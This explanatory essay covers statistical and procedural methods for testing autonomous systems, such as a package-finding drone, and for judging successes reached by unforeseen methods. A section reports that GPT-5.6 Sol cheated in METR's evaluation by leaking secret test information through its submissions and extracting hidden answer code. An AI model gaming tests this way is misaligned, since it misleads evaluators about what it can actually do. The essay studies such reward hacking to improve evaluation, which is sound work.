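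The share is uncertain too. Six in 60 is 10%, which would give a field rate of 92.1%, just above the threshold. But at 90% confidence, the true share could be as high as about 17%, which would give a field rate of 87%. The drone may also use its methods in different proportions in the field, because what it does depends on what it sees. For example, it could follow farm tracks more often in a landscape full of them than it did on the range.

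### Methods that have not appeared yet

Suppose the testers worry that the drone might sometimes follow power lines, but it never did so in 60 sorties. If the probability of this behavior in each sortie were *p*, the chance of not seeing it in 60 sorties would be (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the drone follows power lines in less than about 4.9% of sorties. A quick approximation of this limit is 3 divided by the number of runs, which gives 5% here.

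This limit applies only to a single method that the testers named beforehand, not to all unseen methods combined. If a drone has 20 unusual methods and uses each in 1% of sorties, testers would on average see about nine of them in 60 sorties and miss eleven. The rate of use for each missed method is well below the 4.9% limit, but together these methods would account for about 11% of future sorties.

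The *Good-Turing estimate* deals with the combined total. It takes the number of methods seen exactly once, *f*₁, and divides it by the number of runs:

chance that the next run shows a new method ≈ *f*₁ / *n*.

Compared with the other 59 sorties, any one of the 60 shows a new method only if its method appears exactly once in the full record. The share of such sorties is *f*₁ / 60. For the drone with 20 odd methods, *f*₁ would average about 6.6, which gives the correct answer of 11%.

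Suppose the testers look more closely at the 54 sorties that didn't follow tracks and find that 50 searched the ground, two followed hedges, one followed the fence and one flew to wherever the sheep had gathered. Two methods appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new method on the next sortie is 2/60, or 3.3%. This estimate depends on how finely the testers divide the methods. If they treat the left and right sides of a hedge as different methods, and the drone flew along each side once, the estimate doubles to 6.7%.

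#### Böhme's use in software testing

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this estimate to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. He applied it to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds many random inputs to the software under test. Each input corresponds to an animal caught in the survey, and the input's path through the code corresponds to the animal's species.

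In his example, the fuzzer AFL tested libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path, or one new path every 142,000 inputs. After 24 hours, the number of paths that had appeared exactly once had fallen to 95, and finding a new path would take about 1.3 million inputs.

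No input had crashed the program. A crash would count as a new path, so the chance of a crash on the next input can't exceed the chance of a new path. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) also describes the estimate as an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes an error when no earlier input has. Similarly, the drone would be no more likely to use an unseen method that loses packages than an unseen method of any kind.

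A related formula of Böhme's estimates the total number of paths, but in this example its estimate was too low. After 24 hours, the formula indicated that AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of roughly 5,200. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. Seven years later, *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposed to assess how reliable such estimates of reachable code are.

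#### Where the assumptions fail

The Good-Turing estimate assumes that the frequency of each path or method stays about the same throughout the test. AFL breaks this assumption because it keeps inputs that found new paths and tries variations of them. Böhme found that the estimates still worked reasonably well on six programs, and argues that the bias shrinks as new discoveries become rarer.

An estimate from repeated sorties assumes that the sorties are independent and that the chance of success stays the same. Drone testers seriously violate this assumption if they change the test field after each surprise. They should calculate the estimate only from routine sorties whose conditions they chose beforehand, and exclude sorties flown to search for unexpected methods. They should also start a new estimate when the software or the season changes.

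Böhme stresses that all such claims hold only for inputs the fuzzer can generate. Similarly, 60 sorties on a range with tyre tracks can give an estimate for that range, but not for open country.

The sample sizes also differ. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is less than 1/*n*. This guarantees a typical error below about 0.013 percentage points for 63.6 million inputs, but only below 13 points for 60 sorties. The real error is probably smaller, but the service shouldn't treat 3.3% as precise or take an estimate of zero to mean that the drone has no other methods.

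### Choosing the conditions

The Department of Defense distinguishes the number of test points from their quality and their spread over the operating conditions. Repeating a test under one set of conditions shows how much results vary under those conditions, but not how the system performs under others. The department estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions such as weather, terrain, background clutter and other traffic.

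A *designed experiment* varies several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose the service has 40 sorties and wants to know the effects of light, wind and tyre tracks, each at two levels. If it changes one condition at a time, it might fly 10 sorties in the usual conditions and 10 with each change, so each comparison is 10 sorties against 10. If it instead flies 5 sorties in each of the eight combinations, it can compare the 20 sorties with tracks to the 20 without, and make equally large comparisons for light and wind. The design can also reveal combined effects, such as the drone relying on tracks only at dusk. The crew should fly the combinations in random order, or it may mistake the effect of worn grass or an ageing battery for the effect of wind.

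An average over these conditions can hide a complete failure in one of them. If 5% of sorties are flown in fog and the drone fails all of them, it can still succeed in 95% overall. Whether that is acceptable depends on the requirement. If the drone must reach 90% in each of the eight combinations, each needs its own plan, and even the shortest plan, with 22 sorties per combination, requires 8 × 22 = 176 sorties.

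#### Combinatorial coverage

For larger numbers of conditions, testers can measure which combinations of two or three they have tried. Kuhn shows why combinations matter with two examples from car accidents in *Assured Autonomy*, slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In one, a car's camera failed to recognise a truck because the truck was white and the sky behind it was bright. In the other, the combination of rain, the angle of the car and the position of the sun caused sensors to miss signs, lane markings and pedestrians.

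Kuhn's small example has four tests and four conditions with two values each. In terms of the drone, the tests could be:

| Sortie | Light | Ground | Wind | Tyre tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Grass | Calm | Yes |
| 2 | Day | Heather | Strong | Yes |
| 3 | Dusk | Grass | Calm | No |
| 4 | Day | Heather | Strong | No |

Four conditions form six pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations. The four sorties cover 19 of them, or 79%. The missing ones are dusk with heather, dusk with strong wind, dusk with tracks, grass with strong wind, and heather in calm air. Five well-chosen sorties would cover all 24.

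Kuhn also describes a test in which models classified satellite images by whether they contained an aeroplane. A model trained on 21,151 images of southern California did worse on images of northern California, but a model trained on only 10,849 northern images did not do worse on southern ones. Of the two-way combinations of image features in the northern set, 12% were missing from the southern set, while only 2% of the southern combinations were missing from the northern set. This fits the idea that unseen combinations reduce performance, although one pair of data sets can't show that they did so here.

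High coverage doesn't show that a threshold is met, because a single success with each combination is weak evidence of the success rate. Coverage also includes only the conditions on the list. If nobody had listed tyre tracks, the service could have covered every combination of light, ground and wind without ever removing tyre tracks.

### Performance growth curves

Developers change a system during testing, and its performance usually improves. The Department of Defense recommends plotting measures such as major failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions over time, then fitting a curve. Testers can then estimate when the system will reach the required level and notice early if it falls behind.

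In a common model from reliability engineering, the total number of failures after *t* runs is *a* × *t*ᵇ, where *b* is below 1 if the system is improving. Suppose the drone fails 12 times in its first 40 sorties and 20 times in its first 160. Then *b* = ln(20/12) / ln(160/40), or about 0.37. The current failure rate is *b* times the average rate so far, or 0.37 × 20/160, which is about 4.6%. The average over all 160 sorties is 12.5%, much higher than the model's estimate of the current rate.

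The curve is right only if the model suits the data. The Department of Defense warns against unsuitable models, poor parameter estimates and violated assumptions, and notes that most models don't account for changes in the environment. A smooth curve makes sense when engineers repair one fault after another and leave everything else alone, but retraining can change the drone's behaviour everywhere at once, so it can introduce new faults while removing old ones.

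The drone may also improve by the wrong method. As it learns to follow tyre tracks more reliably, its failures on the range will decline just as the model predicts. The service can use a growth curve to decide when to begin the acceptance test, but it should base acceptance on new sorties flown with a fixed version of the software.

### Pooling results from before and after an update

Suppose the drone completes 40 sorties without a failure, the developers retrain it, and the new version fails 2 of its first 12. The combined record of 2 failures in 52 sorties passes the 52-sortie plan, but the service would be buying the retrained version, which has flown only those last 12. If the two versions were equally reliable, there would be only about a 5% chance that both failures fell among the last 12 sorties.

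DOT&E advises against pooling data from different test events and averaging it. A test plan that uses earlier data should state the conditions the data must come from, how testers scored the failures and which statistical method will combine the results. The guidance concerns test events rather than software updates, but the same reasoning applies to updates, with the added difficulty that the system itself has changed.

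How much of the old record survives depends on the update:

- If developers change only the format of a log, testers can replay recorded flights through both versions. If every decision matches, and the new code runs no slower, they can reasonably pool the sorties.
- If developers repair one separate module, such as the turn at the fence, the old results for recognising markers may still hold. The testers should repeat the boundary tests and enough full sorties to check that the modules still work together.
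- If developers retrain the network that chooses the route, the old sorties are evidence about a different policy. The service should start a new acceptance plan.

In every case, the surroundings and scoring rules must also have stayed the same. Testers should also compare the mix of methods the system used before and after the update, because two versions can both succeed in 99% of sorties on the range while one follows tracks five times as often as the other.

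As a compromise, testers can use Bayesian statistics to give the old results partial weight. If they start by treating all success rates as equally likely, a drone needs 21 clean sorties to bring the probability that its rate exceeds 90% to at least 90%. If they count the old version's 40 clean sorties as 10, the new version needs only 11. In a DOT&E example of a vehicle test that allows one failure, the Bayesian plan takes 2,940 miles and has a 5% producer risk, while the classical plan takes 7,780 miles and has a 58% producer risk.

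Using earlier data reduces the number of new runs needed, but this reduction is misleading if those data no longer describe the system. The old results alone can't determine whether 40 sorties should count as 10, as 30 or not at all. The testers should set the weight before they see the new results, and check whether the drone would also pass without the old results.

The Department of Defense describes test results for systems that keep learning while in use as only a snapshot. Such a system's performance may gradually worsen, or it may lose skills it rarely uses because newer experience overwrites them (*catastrophic forgetting*). If the drone learned on every mission, a summer over grassland could weaken its ability to find packages in snow. The service could freeze the software between approved updates, or fly the same set of winter and summer scenarios at regular intervals and compare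 the results.

### Testing after acceptance

The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after they enter service, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic and difficult scenarios, and *red teams* that try to make the system fail. This work takes staff and money for as long as the system is in use, may interrupt normal operations, and can create privacy and data security problems.

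The weather service flies 30 missions a year and can tolerate three failures. A drone with a true success rate of 90% will fail more than three times in about 35% of years. To stay within that limit in nine years out of ten, it needs a rate of about 94%. If the service investigates whenever a drone fails a fourth time in a year, it will therefore investigate some drones that meet the threshold. But a drone that follows tracks half the time, and so succeeds in 64.5% of missions, would almost certainly reach a fourth failure within the year.

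The service knows how many packages it released, so it can count the missing ones without a survey. It usually won't know where they are, as it would on the range, and a failure may be due to the drone or to a package that sank in a bog or was taken home by a walker. The service should keep the flight log and software version for every mission, including the successful ones, and send a ground party to search again after a sample of missions. If the drone reports nine of ten packages and the party finds the tenth in plain view, the log may show why the drone missed it.

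## Judging a success reached by an unexpected method

When a sortie passes but the flight log shows a method nobody foresaw, the test team has to decide whether the sortie counts. The team can accept the method, accept it within limits, reject the run, or correct the requirement and test again.

Suppose two drones each report all ten markers in time. One followed the tyre tracks. The other, from a different maker, had learned to save battery by landing while it scans. It landed on a knoll, turned its camera slowly across the slopes below, then flew to the next rise and did the same. Neither flight looks like a normal search, so both drones would fail a test of whether they searched "properly".

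### Five questions

The team can settle most cases with five questions. The order matters because testers can answer the first two from records they already have, while the fourth usually requires new runs and the fifth requires operators' time.

| Question | Where the answer comes from | Verdict if the answer is unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Did the outcome really occur? | The testers' own ground truth | Reject the run |
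| Did the system break a stated limit? | Constraint observables | Reject the run |
| Did it break an expectation nobody had written down? | The people the mission affects | Correct the requirement and test again |
| Would the method work under the operating conditions? | New runs in changed conditions | Accept within limits, or correct the requirement and test again |
| Can operators predict the method and work with it? | Trials with operators | Accept within limits |

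If all five answers are favourable, the team accepts the method. Rejecting a run means scoring it as a failure.

The first question settles cases like the stored answer that o3's program returned. The second is nearly as simple, as long as the team enforces the limit even when it looks pointless. If the team forgives a drone that cut a corner over an empty field, it is being unfair to a maker whose drone flew the long way round. The team can still relax the limit for the next test.

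The third question is harder because people often discover an expectation only when something violates it. A useful check is to ask who the unexpected method would leave worse off. A search pilot may dislike seeing a drone sit on a hill, but this harms nobody, whereas a drone sitting in a barley field damages some of the farmer's crop.

When a successful run breaks an unstated expectation that matters, rejecting the run would penalize the maker for the buyer's omission, and accepting it would let the system enter service under an incomplete requirement. Correcting the requirement avoids both problems, but someone has to pay for the new runs. Some expectations are basic enough that the team can state them as limits before testing starts, for example by ruling out any method that reads or alters the scoring.

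For the fourth question, a limit is useful only if the buyer can tell in advance where it applies. The service could use a map to restrict a drone to hilly country, but it could not restrict one to places where tyre tracks lead to the packages, because no such places exist.

A verdict on an unexpected method should apply to every run that used it, including earlier runs that passed without review. Otherwise the score depends on which logs someone happened to read.

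### Applying the questions to the two drones

The drone that followed the tracks passes the first two questions, because the markers were where it reported them and no rule covered tracks. It fails the third, because the weather service expected a drone that could find packages without a trail. It also fails the fourth if it finds few markers once the crew has raked out the tracks. The fifth question no longer matters, although an operator could probably predict this drone's behavior very well.

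The service should correct the requirement and test again with markers dropped from an aircraft. The sorties along the tracks stay on record as passes under the old requirement, but the service can't use them as evidence that the drone meets the new one.

The drone on the knoll takes longer to judge. Suppose it uses 400 watts in flight and 40 watts on the ground with its camera running. An hour of flight uses 400 watt-hours, while 40 minutes of flight and 20 on the ground use 280, or 30% less.

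The system's reports match the survey, but the team should check how far away the markers were. An error of one degree in the camera's direction shifts a reported position by about 5 metres at a distance of 300 metres and by more than 10 at 600. The rules count a report as false if no marker lies within 10 metres of the reported position, so beyond some distance the method's correct sightings will be counted as false.

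The drone stayed inside the fence, and no rule forbade landing. The testers could ask the farmer, the ground crew and anyone else who uses the land whether it broke an unwritten expectation. The farmer might be concerned about sheep, for example, or someone else might point out that the knoll is a burial mound.

Next, the crew flies the drone over flat ground, long heather and snow. On flat ground it may search from the air, which is fine if it still finds enough markers. If it keeps landing in heather that blocks its view, the service could limit it to grassland or send it back for more training.

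The fifth question raises a problem that the scores would never show. An operator who sees the drone motionless on the ground may assume it has crashed and send a truck. A status message would prevent this.

The testers will probably accept the drone within limits, with no landings near people, livestock or protected sites. If the maker has to change the software to enforce those limits, the testers must also decide how much of the earlier test record still applies.

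### How one scoring rule changed a result 24-fold

Evaluators of AI agents face the same decision when a model passes by exploiting a test. In an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June 2026, the score depended largely on how METR (2026) treated such runs.

METR's measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long people take to complete it, and models usually do worse on longer tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) explains in a note on the measure's limitations that the horizon refers to an amount of human labour, so a horizon of ten hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for ten hours.

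METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same supporting software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

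| How METR counts a run with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Transformer notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

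An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. A model solves 80% of four-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite, it succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate on the long tasks is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the success rate falls by the same number of points each time the task length doubles, the model's 50% horizon is roughly 9 hours, 16 hours or 256 hours, respectively. The 256-hour figure is far longer than any task the model attempted, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption about how the rate falls.

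METR's real suite has a similar weakness, since only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs tasks a model can't solve to put an upper bound on its ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval for its estimated ability ran from 5 to 66 hours.

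METR does not regard any of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measurement. The figure of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR trusts the suite. Discarding the runs with cheating left no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for that figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having found the cheating, because any cheating it missed still counts as a success.

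Changing the tasks had much less effect. When METR (2026) moved to this suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the old intervals.

The three rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer who wants to know how often the model will deliver legitimate work, but it can understate what the model is able to do, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model can satisfy the scorer. Discarding the runs is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on those tasks without cheating as it did on the rest. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those runs will make its score too high.

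METR's definition of cheating also covers two of the five questions. A strategy that the task disallows breaks a stated limit, so the run fails. Exploiting a bug may break only an unwritten expectation, in which case repairing the task and running it again is more informative than failing the run.

METR instead based its overall judgement on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

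METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should make high horizons easier to measure, but METR still needs a rule for runs that involve cheating. Some of the open-ended tasks also rely on people's judgement. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful.

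Human task times add another uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that including failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation, probably because such errors affect old and new models alike. Cheating that becomes more common in newer models would bias the estimated speed, because it would affect those models more.

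### The AlphaDogfight trials

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the final of a contest between programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. According to Space War's *AlphaDogfight trials foreshadow future of human-machine symbiosis* (2020), the winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, beat those of seven other companies and then defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in all five fights.

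Much of the program's success came from an unusual tactic. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the program turned towards its opponent at the start of every fight in the first three rounds. It flew straight at the other aircraft while firing its gun and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training, US pilots are normally not allowed to come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* adds that the program's accurate shots often came in the first merge, when the two aircraft meet.

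These accounts show that the program routinely used head-on attacks against other programs, but they are weaker evidence of how much it needed them against the human pilot.

The first of the five questions has a clear answer inside the simulator, where the program won. The contest evidently allowed the tactic, so the program broke no stated limit. The training rule applied to people, presumably to keep them from dying in practice fights. Whether the same expectation applies here depends on who is on board. A buyer of uncrewed aircraft might accept some collisions if the losses favoured its side, but very few buyers would accept them if the program flew an aircraft with a pilot in it.

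The tactic's value in real combat is much less certain. The Decoder notes that the simulated jets carried only a forward-facing gun, which forced them into close fights. An opponent with missiles might never let the program get that close.

The timing is also tight. Two jets flying towards each other at 200 metres per second close at 400 metres per second, so they cover 100 feet in less than a tenth of a second. If a real aircraft's sensors reported the opponent's position a tenth of a second late, it would be about 40 metres out of date, more than the 30 metres that separated the simulated aircraft.

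David Honey, DARPA's acting deputy director, said at the opening of the competition that the agency's tools were ready for designers of weapons systems to use. He was speaking about the tools in general, before the program was tested against the human pilot, so he was not judging head-on attacks.

It would be fairest to accept the wins as evidence of skill only in simulated gun fights. Before anyone flew the program in a real aircraft, the buyer would have to state a minimum distance and test again, with realistic sensors and opponents that carry missiles. If the program still won, the tactic would have been one useful method among several, but a loss would mean that the earlier score had depended largely on the rules of the contest.

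### Better methods and predictable ones

A buyer that rejects every unexpected method gives up much of what it paid for. The drone on the knoll uses 30% less energy because nobody required it to stay in the air. A weather service that insisted on parallel lanes could buy a simpler machine that flies them automatically.

The main objections to novel methods come from the people who have to use the system. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from an American defence think tank, accepts that tactics a system learns in training may improve performance, but warns that they can hinder adoption later if developers don't balance them against the concerns of testers and operators. It therefore recommends that developers prioritise explainability for operators from the start and work alongside operators early in a programme.

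AlphaDogfight was part of a larger DARPA programme that, according to The Decoder, also aimed to increase pilots' confidence in their AI counterparts. A tactic that wins fights but frightens a pilot flying alongside would work against that aim.

Official policy on weapons seems to favour predictability. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires testing and other measures that provide sufficient confidence that these systems "function as anticipated" in realistic environments. Read strictly, any surprising tactic would fail this requirement.

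However, the rest of the text supports a looser reading. The tests must assume adversaries who adapt, and such adversaries would soon learn a tactic that never varied. The directive also requires a system to complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints that match commanders' and operators' intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator. These clauses limit what the weapon may do, where and for how long, but they don't prescribe its manoeuvres, so a new manoeuvre could comply if its effects and limits stay as anticipated. Scharre (2023) observes that the directive's previous version told testers to "ensure" these things, and calls the new wording softer.

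The policy may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revised targeting doctrine from April describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them. Those people can intervene usefully only if they can tell an unusual tactic from a fault.

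How much predictability a system needs depends on how closely people work with it. A drone flying alone over a fenced field can surprise its operator fairly often without harm, but an aircraft flying beside a human pilot can't. Operators also get better at predicting a system as they watch it. Suppose their ten-minute predictions of the drone's position are wrong by 400 metres on average. If the error falls to 120 metres after they watch five sorties, the method was only unfamiliar, and a short course will solve most of the problem. If the error stays at 400 metres, the service needs limits on the drone's behaviour or a display that shows its next move.

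### Changing the criteria after seeing the results

Each verdict can change the score, so a team that knows the score can bias it, even unintentionally. A drone with a true success rate of 85% has only about a 3% chance of completing the 22-sortie plan without a failure. If the testers look closely only at failed sorties and excuse half of them, citing a fox or bad light, the drone's chance of passing rises to about 18%, even though each excuse may sound reasonable.

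A team that distrusts a maker may make the opposite error, studying only the maker's successes and rejecting the unusual ones. To avoid both errors, reviewers should apply the same procedure to successes and failures, for instance by examining every sortie that took an unusual route, whatever its result.

A team can't list unexpected methods in advance, but it can decide in advance how to judge them. Before the first scored run, it should write down the questions reviewers will answer, who the reviewers will be, what verdict follows from each answer, and what happens if they disagree. It should also choose the rule for the main score, as METR did with its standard rule that cheating counts as failure.

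Reviewers should not know how their verdict will affect the score. A reviewer who knows that one more failure will end a two-year programme may be more willing to excuse a strange flight. Reviewers need the log, the survey and the images to establish whether the drone found the markers. They don't need the maker's name, the software version or the number of failures so far. Someone outside the review can count the failures. To check whether results are swaying the reviewers, the team can include pairs of sorties that used the same method, one successful and one not, and see whether the reviewers approve of the method only when it succeeded.

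The team should then publish the score under each reasonable rule, along with the number of runs affected. For the drone that followed tracks in 6 of 60 successful sorties, the results would be:

| Sorties along the tracks | Successes | Success rate, with 90% confidence | Shows the 90% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 60 of 60 | At least 96% | Yes |
| Discarded | 54 of 54 | At least 96% | Yes |
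| Count as failures | 54 of 60 | At least 83% | No |

A reader can see that acceptance depends on six sorties and can ask about them. But unless a main rule is chosen beforehand, the maker will quote the first row and its competitors will quote the last.

A team can take these precautions and still follow the advice from CNAS that programme offices should keep revising their main performance measures with testers and operators, as long as it revises the measures only between tests. CNAS has a good reason for this advice, since technical measures may not correspond to performance in use.

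The same discipline applies to the verdict "correct the requirement and test again." Suppose the service decides that a limit on total collection time would serve it better than separate limits on search time and false reports. It could use the logs to score the old sorties under the new limit, and the drone might pass. That result can help the service decide whether another test is worthwhile, but the service shouldn't accept the drone on that basis, because it chose the new limit knowing which sorties had failed. At four sorties a day, a new 22-sortie test takes less than a week.
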